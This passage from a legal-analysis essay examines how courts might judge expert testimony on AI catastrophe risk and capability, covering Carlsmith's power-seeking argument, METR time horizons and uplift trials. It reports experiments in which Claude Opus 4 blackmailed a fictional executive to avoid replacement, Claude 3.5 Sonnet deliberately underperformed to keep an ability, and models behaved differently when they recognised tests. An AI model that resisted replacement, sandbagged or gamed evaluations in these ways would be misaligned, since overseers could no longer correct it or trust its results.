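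Under cross-examination, Schneider saw medical records that put Engilis's body mass index at about 33 (30 counts as obese), and conceded that he couldn't say whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity does not cause this type of cancer, since in 34 years of practice he had seen both fat and thin people get it. He also mentioned an article he had found on Google the night before, which apparently reported that only three of forty studies had found a link.

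Schneider's written report contained none of this reasoning, though he may have been right about obesity. In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, Judge Christen (2025) upheld the exclusion of his opinion. She accepted that doctors may rely on clinical experience, especially with rare diseases, but said that a "mere talismanic invocation" of it is not enough. She also rejected the idea that Rule 702 favours admission. Some of the court's earlier decisions had said the rule had a "liberal thrust". The judge in charge of the Roundup cases had once called the Ninth Circuit "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions than other circuits", according to Faegre Drinker's *Clearing the Weeds*. Christen applied the old text of the rule because the trial judge had ruled two weeks before the amendment took effect, but she wrote that the result would be the same under either version.

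In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit relied on *Engilis* to uphold the exclusion of an expert who had given no factual or methodological basis for his opinion. The Sixth Circuit had already held in 2024 that an expert who relied on one study and ignored contrary ones without good reason lacked sufficient data. But the Sixth Circuit may not be consistent. Reed Smith's *Ninth Circuit Gets on Board with the Rule 702 Amendments*, a blog post by a law firm that welcomes strict screening, complains that a later Sixth Circuit decision overlooked the amendment, although that decision also upheld an exclusion.

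In Musk's lawsuit, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited *Engilis* for the principle that a judge may examine an expert's reasoning, and she applied it to Musk's damages expert. She excluded Russell's opinion on catastrophe for other reasons, so she did not decide whether it followed from his evidence.

### A catastrophe claim as a chain

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good subject for this test because it sets out every step of its argument. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six estimates gives the probability that all six are true.

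| Premise | Estimate in 2021 | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at tasks that bring power, carry out plans, and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
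| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, perhaps over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The note announcing the change gave only the new overall figure, so an opposing lawyer would want to know which of the component probabilities had changed and why.

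The first two links have the most data behind them. Researchers can measure what AI systems do, and progress since 2021 has outpaced most forecasts, so a witness today could defend a figure above 65 per cent for the first link, though the witness would still have to judge how far current trends will continue. For the second link, Russell cited massive private investment as evidence of incentives, and Gonzalez Rogers admitted that opinion. But the investment shows only that people want capable AI. A witness would have to explain why people would want systems that make their own plans when narrower tools might do the job.

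The experiments on misbehaving models are relevant to the third link. They show that training can produce behaviour that developers did not intend, and in one case that changing the training instructions removed most of it. But the premise compares how hard it is to build two kinds of advanced system, and nobody has built either. The fourth link also has some experimental support, since models have blackmailed fictional executives to avoid replacement. The witness would still have to rely on judgement to infer a trillion dollars of real damage from a threatening email in a test.

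There is almost no direct evidence for the fifth link. This link depends on whether people would notice early failures and correct them in time, and on how AI systems and people would compete for power. A witness could compare AI with other dangers that governments have or haven't controlled, but would have to defend the comparison. The sixth link is partly a question of values, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. It hardly affects the total, and a jury would probably consider the permanent loss of human control bad enough on its own.

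Under the Zoloft rule, a witness who wanted to present the final 5 per cent would have to defend every premise. *Milward* would help with some of them. For example, several individually weak experiments could together support the third premise, because they all bear on the same question. They couldn't make up for a lack of evidence on the fifth, which is a separate question. Carlsmith called his total a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate" and said his main aim was to make debate more productive. A judge could reasonably exclude the total under *Joiner* but let a witness testify about the premises supported by data.

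### How much the answer depends on each link

Because the total is the product of the estimates, doubling any one of them doubles it. If the third premise were 80 per cent likely, the total would be about 10 per cent. If the fifth were 5 per cent likely, the total would fall to about 0.6 per cent, even if the evidence for the others was strong. Small changes in the same direction also compound. Raising each of the first five estimates by ten percentage points gives a total of 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8 per cent.

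Long chains of reasoning can make a risk look too small. If an argument has ten steps, each 99 per cent certain, its conclusion is about 90 per cent likely. But someone reluctant to go above 90 per cent for any step will calculate only 35 per cent.

People also find it hard to assume that the earlier steps are true when estimating a later one. Suppose two steps each have a 90 per cent chance if AI is hard to control and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy, and that hard and easy are equally likely. Each step then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying these gives 25 per cent. But the chance of both is 41 per cent, because the first step coming true is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the second more likely. A chain may also omit other routes to disaster. Carlsmith covered only AI systems that seek power, and noted many other reasons to worry about AI.

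Multiplying a chain of probabilities can just as easily produce a figure that is too high. If the true probability of one step is 1 in 1,000 but the forecaster never goes below 5 per cent, the result will be 50 times too high. A premise may also contain unstated conditions. The fifth, for instance, is true only if every government and company that tries to regain control fails. Someone who listed those attempts separately might arrive at a much lower figure.

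One way to check for these problems is to divide the argument differently and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 per cent. This is some evidence that the number of steps did not produce the result, but Carlsmith chose both sets of estimates, so they could share the same mistakes.

### From laboratory models to deployed systems

Using a laboratory test of an AI model to support a claim about catastrophe has some of the same weaknesses as using the mouse studies to explain Joiner's cancer. The mice received far more PCBs than Joiner did, and the models in the blackmail test had an unusually strong motive and a convenient secret to exploit. The mice also developed a different cancer from Joiner's, while the models threatened one fictional person and did not take control of anything.

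In other respects the AI evidence is stronger. The blackmail test covered 16 models from several developers, whereas Joiner's experts had no results from a second species. Researchers can also test the same model that a company sells, while Joiner's experts had to extrapolate from mice to people.

But tests on AI systems could mislead in ways that tests on mice would not. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's premises, includes the condition that some AI systems will be able to tell whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so tests might understate the danger. Tests might also overstate it if models are only acting out a role.

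How far the witness has to extrapolate depends on the claim. If it concerns a model already in use, the company could compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of that use. Extrapolating to much more capable future systems is arguably a bigger step than extrapolating from mice to humans. Toxicologists can check whether chemicals that harmed animals went on to harm people, but nobody has a record of AI test results followed by catastrophes. The witness would need to explain why the cause of the bad behaviour would still be present in those systems, which is the kind of explanation Joiner's lawyers never gave.

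Courts may be cautious about reports of AI systems misbehaving in ordinary use, as they are about similar evidence in medicine. In *Cavallo v. Star Enterprises*, a case in the National Academies chapter, a toxicologist blamed a woman's breathing problems on jet fuel vapour, relying solely on reports of other people who had become ill after similar exposure. The judge excluded the opinion because such reports do not show how often the illness occurs without exposure or rule out other causes. Twenty reports of AI agents deleting files would have the same weakness without information about how many agents were working and how often human staff make the same mistake. Such reports can still support an opinion that also rests on other evidence.

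### Inferring safety from the lack of disasters

An expert who concludes that AI is safe because it has not caused a catastrophe also has an analytical gap to close. If the risk were 26 per cent a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe. Ten safe years would therefore barely rule out a risk that almost anyone would find intolerable. A company could instead cite billions of harmless conversations with its chatbot, which would be strong evidence about harms that a single conversation could cause, but not about harms that require abilities the chatbot doesn't have.

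A lack of harm is good evidence of safety when the harm would probably have appeared by now if the danger were real. *Milward* illustrates this, although it concerned a disease. APL is so rare that the lack of statistically significant studies did not show that benzene was safe. But Lynch distinguished the case from others in which large studies had found no link, and Smith himself said that if no exposed workers in the studies had developed APL, one could hypothesise that benzene did not cause it.

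The expert would therefore have to show that past AI systems had the ability and the opportunity to cause a disaster. Carlsmith's argument applies only to systems with the three properties in his first premise, so good behaviour by systems without them is little evidence against it. If systems with those properties worked for years without seeking power, that would count against his fourth premise.

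An engineer might testify to never having seen an AI system resist being switched off in a long career. This testimony would be like Schneider's recollection that both fat and thin patients had developed leukaemia. Under *Engilis*, the engineer would need to explain in the report how many systems this experience covered, what they could do, whether any had a reason to resist, and why future systems would behave the same way.

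## Deciding how strongly the expert may put it

Whether an opinion follows from the data can depend on a single word. Tests might support the statement that an AI model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, but not that it will ignore one. Lawyers have a reason to prefer the stronger statement. As Capra notes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), a qualified opinion has less effect on a jury, even when the qualification is correct.

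### "A reasonable degree of scientific certainty"

American lawyers often ask experts whether they hold an opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", a phrase that came from lawyers rather than scientists. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Use of the Term "Reasonable Scientific Certainty"* (2016) traces it to a 1935 Illinois case in which a lawyer asked a witness whether he could determine with such certainty why a boat had capsized. In 1969 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, connected the phrase to admissibility. It wrote that courts should generally admit a well-trained witness's opinion if the witness believed it was reasonably certain in scientific or engineering terms, but it did not explain what such certainty meant.

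No scientific field defines "reasonable" certainty, so each witness sets their own threshold. Jurors may connect the phrase with proof beyond reasonable doubt, while judges may take it to mean much less. In a 2005 bite-mark case, the First Circuit interpreted the phrase using a law dictionary's definition, which requires only that something be more likely than not. An expert who was 51 per cent sure and one who was 99 per cent sure could therefore both use it.

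In March 2016 the commission, which advised the Justice Department, voted by a large majority that lawyers and judges should stop requiring these words. That September, according to the Department of Justice's *Recommendations of the National Commission on Forensic Science* (2016), the attorney general told the department's laboratories to make sure their examiners did not use them. Prosecutors had to avoid them too, unless a judge or the law required otherwise.

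Some courts still require experts to say that they hold their opinions to a "reasonable degree of certainty." The federal rules don't, and the supreme courts of Hawaii and Nebraska have rejected the requirement. But the National Commission on Forensic Science found that appeals courts in some places had imposed it, and that elsewhere judges or lawyers believed it was necessary. The requirement is most persistent in injury cases; Pennsylvania courts, for example, have long expected doctors to state opinions on causation to a reasonable degree of medical certainty. The 2023 committee note in the U.S. Code warns forensic experts against the phrase if their method is subjective, but makes an exception where the law governing the claim requires a particular degree of certainty.

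### The 2023 change to Rule 702(d)

Capra first proposed a more direct rule against overstatement than the one the committee adopted. His draft added a clause (e), under which a witness could not "overstate the conclusions" that the method reasonably supported. He gave the committee a digest of cases suggesting that forensic experts had overstated their findings in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases.

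The Justice Department opposed the draft because the department was writing its own rules for its experts' language. Committee members also worried that lawyers would argue over individual words, such as an expert's statement that a driver had "definitely" caused an accident, and that judges would have to find alternatives. The committee settled for rewording clause (d) to apply to the opinion itself. Its note says that an opinion must "stay within the bounds" of what the expert's basis and method can support, but that judges need not "nitpick" in search of perfect wording.

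The National Academies chapter illustrates overstatement with the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Machado-Erazo* (2018). Prosecutors wanted to show that two gang members' phones had been near the wooded area where police found a murdered man. Phone records show which tower handled a call, but a phone does not always connect to the nearest one. Prosecutors therefore promised that their expert, an FBI agent, would describe only the phones' general location. At trial he said the phones had been within "a half mile" of a particular tower.

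The D.C. Circuit held that the trial judge should not have allowed this, but it upheld the convictions because the other evidence was strong. The court objected that the prosecutors had not disclosed the specific distances beforehand and that no judge had checked whether the agent could estimate them reliably. The National Academies chapter presents the case more broadly, as one about the limits of the technology.

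An expert who does more work may be able to give a stronger opinion. In 2022 the same court upheld testimony from an agent who had driven around the area to measure the signals from its towers, a method called drive testing. He had first confirmed that the network had not changed since the crime.

A limited opinion can also be useful. In a case about a clinic that supplied painkillers, a medical expert could not say that any particular prescription was illegitimate. The Eighth Circuit still upheld the admission of his testimony because it helped the jury see how the clinic differed from ordinary clinics.

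But careful wording doesn't make an unreliable method admissible. In the kidnapping case with the Ford engineer, a fibre analyst told the jury that her technique could never show that a fibre came from one source and no other. The Seventh Circuit approved her testimony. One judge, writing separately, thought the trial court should have excluded it because the government had not shown that the method was reliable. He added that she had implied a match anyway, by repeatedly saying that one would not expect two random fibres to share all the features she had found.

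### Ways to state an uncertain opinion

An expert can give a probability with a range. Suppose an AI agent deletes a protected file in 50 of 1,000 trials. An engineer could testify that the failure rate under those conditions is about 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 4 to 6.5 per cent. The interval allows only for chance variation in the trials, so the engineer would have to address separately any differences between the trials and the way customers use the agent. If a range comes from judgement instead of repeated trials, the expert needs to explain both ends of it.

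A likelihood ratio, like the one the DNA program produced in *Gissantaner*, describes the strength of a piece of evidence:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Suppose a safety test flags 80 per cent of models that have a hidden flaw and 4 per cent of models that don't. A flag is then 20 times as likely if the model has the flaw. If 100 models in 10,000 have the flaw, the test will flag 80 of them and 396 of the 9,900 sound models. Only about 17 per cent of the flagged models are therefore flawed, not the 95 per cent that someone might infer from the ratio of 20.

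The ratio lets an expert report how much a test result changes the odds that the flaw is present, without claiming to know how common the flaw is. But calculating it requires results from cases where the answer is already known. Nobody can calculate a ratio for the blackmail experiments as evidence of a coming catastrophe, because nobody knows how often such results would appear either if a catastrophe were coming or if one were not.

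An expert can state a conclusion conditionally without claiming that the condition is true. The engineer might say, "If the agent can also delete the backups, one mistake like this would destroy the data permanently." Other witnesses can tell the jury whether the customer had given the agent that permission. The committee's 2000 note in the U.S. Code allows experts to rely on hypothetical facts that the evidence supports. However, jurors may remember the testimony about destroyed data and forget that it depended on a condition.

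An expert can also use words with fixed definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses this scale, as reported by Verma, Howgego and Padma:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% |
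| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

On this scale, the engineer could call it "very unlikely" that the agent will delete a protected file in any one trial. Other organisations define the same words differently. On the American intelligence agencies' scale, for example, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). An expert therefore has to say which scale they are using.

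Even the numbers can be ambiguous. Dethier's *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023) notes that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics. Frequentist statistics treats probability as how often something happens in repeated trials, while Bayesian statistics treats it as a degree of belief. Dethier concludes that the IPCC's terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim.

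### How differently people read the same words

In 2014 researchers led by the psychologist David Budescu published a study of how more than 10,000 people in 24 countries understood sentences from IPCC reports. One sentence said it was "very likely" that heatwaves and heavy rain would continue to become more frequent. The IPCC meant a probability above 90 per cent, but Fordham Now reports that the vast majority took it to mean around 70 per cent. Putting the numbers next to the words helped people understand the terms as the IPCC intended, and doubled the share who did so for the most extreme terms.

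Specialists also disagree about what such words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less. One thought it described conditions in which 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This may be because even a 10 per cent chance of setting off an avalanche is high for someone deciding whether to ski. An AI researcher might similarly call extinction "likely" at 10 per cent because the stakes are so great, and a juror could not tell that from the word alone.

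Words for small probabilities cause a different problem. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people mostly connected "unlikely" and "improbable" with things that never happen. Adding a number after the word, as in "unlikely (20% chance)", still led people towards outcomes at or beyond the extreme, but putting the number first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)", did not. A witness who thinks an AI catastrophe is improbable but possible should therefore give the number first.

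### Being confident about a small risk

The National Commission on Forensic Science asked how a juror could understand an expert who was reasonably certain that evidence was "probably" linked to a source. Such testimony is hard to follow because it combines an estimate ("probably") with the expert's confidence in that estimate ("reasonably certain"). The engineer in the file-deletion example can be very confident that the failure rate is close to 5 per cent and still expect the next test run to go well.

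Rule 702's "more likely than not" standard applies to the expert's method, not to the event, so an expert can testify reliably that a risk is 5 per cent even though the event probably won't happen. A court that still requires "reasonable certainty" could easily apply that phrase mistakenly to the event instead of the estimate, and then no engineer could warn a jury about a risk below 50 per cent.

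### The yearly risk argued over in Oakland

Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell a figure of 1 to 3 per cent for the yearly risk. People could easily misunderstand how large that risk is, whether or not anyone could validate the figure.

If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through any one year safely is 99 per cent. The chance of getting through ten is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4 per cent, so the ten-year risk is about 9.6 per cent. In general, for a yearly risk *p* over *n* years:

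total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 3 per cent a year, the ten-year risk is about 26 per cent. Multiplying 3 by 10 gives 30 per cent, which is too high because it counts the risk in later years even when the catastrophe has already happened.

The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If it started at 3 per cent and halved every year, the ten-year total would be only about 6 per cent. If it rose steadily from 1 to 3 per cent, the total would be about 18 per cent.

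The choice of period also affects how alarming the figure sounds. A constant risk of 1 to 3 per cent a year becomes 63 to 95 per cent over a century. A lawyer who quoted those totals would be extending a ten-year estimate far beyond its stated period. An expert should give the yearly figure, the period it covers and the assumption that connects them.

Estimates are easier to compare when they cover the same length of time. In Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, an Anthropic safety researcher gives a risk of more than 10 per cent over the next ten years. At a constant rate, that is at least a little over 1 per cent a year, which is consistent with the figure from Oakland, though the match does not show that either estimate is right.

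### Rewriting two overstated claims

Musk's lawyer told the judge that it was "a real risk" that AI could kill everyone, according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*. A lawyer's argument doesn't have to satisfy Rule 702, but an expert's opinion does, and "a real risk" could mean one in a million or one in three. A witness who tried to sound more definite might overstate the claim:

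> To a reasonable degree of scientific certainty, AI will escape human control and kill us all.

If the witness's evidence were the blackmail experiment, this would be closer to what it supports:

> In a 2025 experiment, the AI model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 96 per cent of runs after learning that he was about to replace it. This shows that a model can act against its operator without anyone training or telling it to. If a far more capable system behaved this way while controlling essential infrastructure, and nobody could shut it down, the result could be catastrophic, though the experiment does not show how likely that is.

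The new version limits the finding to what happened in the test and makes the claim about catastrophe conditional. A judge might still exclude the third sentence if nothing else in the case supported its conditions. The witness could not fix this by adding "my personal estimate is 5 per cent", because admitting that a number is a guess does not make it reliable.

A company's expert might overstate the opposite claim:

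> Our AI system is safe, and people can always switch it off.

Suppose the company had told the system to stop in 1,000 trials and it had stopped every time. The expert could then say:

> This version stopped in all 1,000 of our trials. If those trials are representative of ordinary use, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. We did not test whether someone could make it resist, and these results do not cover later versions.

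A failure rate just under 0.3 per cent would still mean almost 3,000 failures in a million attempts to stop the system. To claim with the same confidence that the system stops at least 999 times in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

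## Taking a claim about AI capabilities through the whole rule

Imagine a lawsuit over whether a company released an AI model with adequate safeguards. The plaintiff calls an engineer who tests AI models for a living, and she offers three statements:

1. This model completes software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours.
2. It could help someone with no laboratory training grow a dangerous virus.
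3. Within two years, AI models will complete software tasks that take a skilled person a year.

Her experience easily qualifies her to give the first opinion. It covers only part of the second, because she may know how the model answers questions about viruses without knowing which laboratory steps beginners fail at. The third requires forecasting skill, which she may not have learned from testing current models.

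### Software tasks that take 12 hours

The first statement relies on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. METR uses its benchmark to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

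chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 12-hour task, an 80 per cent chance for a 3-hour task and a 20 per cent chance for a 48-hour task.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally.

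The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks. Thirty-one took at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of those (METR, 2026). None of its tasks took more than 30 hours, as METR (2026) acknowledged in March, so the upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than normal by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

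The method still does well on most of the Daubert factors. Anyone with access to the model and tasks can repeat the test, METR publishes its analysis code, and outsiders have used its data to look for mistakes. The estimate also comes with a stated margin of error, even if a large one. A judge should probably admit the opinion, but not in the engineer's words, since "completes" suggests that the model nearly always succeeds. Under clause (d) she could say:

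> On METR's early-2026 software tasks, we estimate that this model succeeds half the time when a task would take a skilled person new to the project about 12 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 5 to 66 hours.

The phrase "half the time" also needs explaining. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks about that long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer with one task therefore can't assume that trying again will help.

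The engineer would have more trouble if her data came mainly from the company that made the model. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions, but readers still can't check its conclusions against that evidence. In a lawsuit, a judge could order the company to show the evidence to the other side in confidence, and would have good reason to doubt an opinion whose basis stayed secret.

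### What a benchmark score can hide

A model may have seen the test questions during training, so a high score may partly reflect memory. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems to match a popular school mathematics benchmark. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. METR keeps some of its tasks private to reduce this risk. The engineer should be able to say whether the test questions were public before the company trained the model.

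A benchmark may also not measure the ability it is named for. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, while real work is often messier. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

Tests on real work show a similar gap. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them top its index of AI capabilities. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI, working without help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running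 a trained model.

The technology writer Ramez Naam puts the gap much higher in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He finds that the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time is 33 times longer on estimates derived from METR's benchmark than on OpenAI's internal work. The comparison is rough because he inferred the benchmark figures from Epoch's index. But given this difference, the engineer should not tell a jury that the model can do 12 hours of an employee's job, because that would leave an analytical gap between a test on tidy tasks and a conclusion about ordinary work.

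Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Before a full evaluation, METR chooses the tools the model will use and adjusts them on a separate set of practice tasks. It later checks whether the model had a large enough budget of text. A model that fails because of a badly chosen tool may look incapable when it isn't. A model can also look more capable than it is if it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, so METR has people review suspicious runs.

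Finally, a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail experiment. This can also affect capability scores. In 2024 Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove that ability. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high score is.

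For the same reason, old failures are more misleading about current models than old successes. If a model solved a task in February, its successors can probably solve it too, but a newer model may also solve tasks that the February model failed. The February score is appropriate in this lawsuit because the dispute concerns the model the company released. It would be a poor guide to the models available in December, when the newest could handle tasks several times longer.

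### Helping a novice do something harmful

The engineer might support her second statement with evidence that the model answers difficult virology questions. This would show that the model has knowledge, but not that a beginner could use it. The beginner might misunderstand an instruction, contaminate a sample or fail to notice a mistake in the model's answer. A search engine might have provided the same help.

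A better method is a human-comparison trial. Researchers randomly assign novices to two groups, give both groups internet access but only one the model, and compare how many in each group finish the task. For safety, they use a harmless procedure that requires skills similar to those needed for the dangerous one, and a biologist has to explain why the two are similar enough.

If 12 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 4 of 40 succeed without it, the model appears to triple the success rate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 37 percentage points. The engineer could say that the model probably helped, but not that it reliably triples a novice's chances.

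In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of this type with 100 participants, half of them biology experts and half students. Those who had GPT-4 and the internet answered questions about creating a biological threat slightly better than those who had only the internet, but the differences were not statistically significant. The participants wrote answers and did no laboratory work. The result is also weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026, so neither side could use it to settle the engineer's claim.

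Trials can compare two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final results after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids a problem in METR's earlier trials, where some developers refused to work without AI. But it was a pilot on one research task, so it can't show how much either model would help a novice in a laboratory.

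The engineer would also have to say whether she tested the model with its safeguards on, which shows what an ordinary customer could get from it, or off, which shows what the model can produce without them. Because the lawsuit is about the safeguards, the plaintiff probably needs both tests.

If the engineer has only benchmark scores, a judge should exclude her second statement, but she could still testify to the scores if they help the jury. If there were also a well-run trial of this model and a biologist to explain the procedure, the judge could admit a narrower opinion about how much the model helped people in that trial. The word "could" would not make the broader claim reliable, since almost any source of information could help someone.

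### Where models will be in two years

The third statement extends a trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that METR's November update found the newest models completing tasks that take a person about a work week, with time horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives slower earlier estimates, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in the first part of 2025, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run.

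This table applies each rate for two years, starting from a horizon of 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 11 times | 450 hours |
| 185 days | 15 times | 620 hours |
| 135 days | 42 times | 1,700 hours |
| 3.6 months | 102 times | 4,100 hours |

The engineer's prediction comes true only if the horizon keeps doubling at least once every 4.3 months or so. ErnestScribbler found that different ways of analysing METR's data changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, which makes the past trend fairly reliable. But small errors compound in a forecast, so if the true doubling time is within 10 per cent of four months, the horizon could grow by a factor of anywhere from about 44 to 102 over two years.

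The trend may also change. Companies have made models better at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and they can't keep increasing its share of their computing budgets forever. The doublings also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

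Work that requires judgement may follow a different trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. A year-long software project probably includes a lot of this work.

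Even well-informed people have predicted both too little progress and too much. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. By March she thought this was much too low, and by November the newest models had reached roughly the top of her range. But ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, and GPT-5 reached little more than two hours.

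The forecast may not fit the case, since the capabilities of future models don't show whether the company had adequate safeguards on this model. If the case concerned future risks, a judge should still exclude the words "will complete". The engineer could testify to the past trend and say where it would lead if it continued, giving the range of doubling times. To put a probability on that result, she would need more than the trend, such as a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions.

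### When a machine gives the opinion

Instead of calling the engineer, the plaintiff might ask an AI system whether the model could help a novice and offer the printed answer as evidence, but nobody can cross-examine the system about its answer. Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI to reach an opinion, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the output alone or through a witness who only ran the system.

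In August 2025 the federal rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the rule, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702(a) to (d) if the same evidence would count as expert testimony from a person.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a mixed response. A few commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted the rule to always require an expert, but others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

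The committee's revised draft covers only products of artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced its output, though in exceptional circumstances other proof would do. The party offering the output would also have to give reasonable notice. The draft note tells judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the people or situation in the case
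- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert could make up for the missing explanation by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Large language models raise this problem because their developers can't fully explain individual answers. A model's printed opinion about novices and viruses would probably fail this test, because strong scores in coding wouldn't validate its judgement about laboratory work.

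On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to release the revised rule for public comment. It planned to have AI and legal experts examine the draft at its autumn meeting, partly to help decide whether any rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. The obstacles include the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI.

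Judges can also consult the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), part of the fourth edition of their reference manual. The manual does not bind judges, but its general advice applies to AI evidence. A good validation study of a new system could therefore be enough, unless some step from the system's training to its answer is unreliable.

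## When courts admitted unvalidated forensic methods

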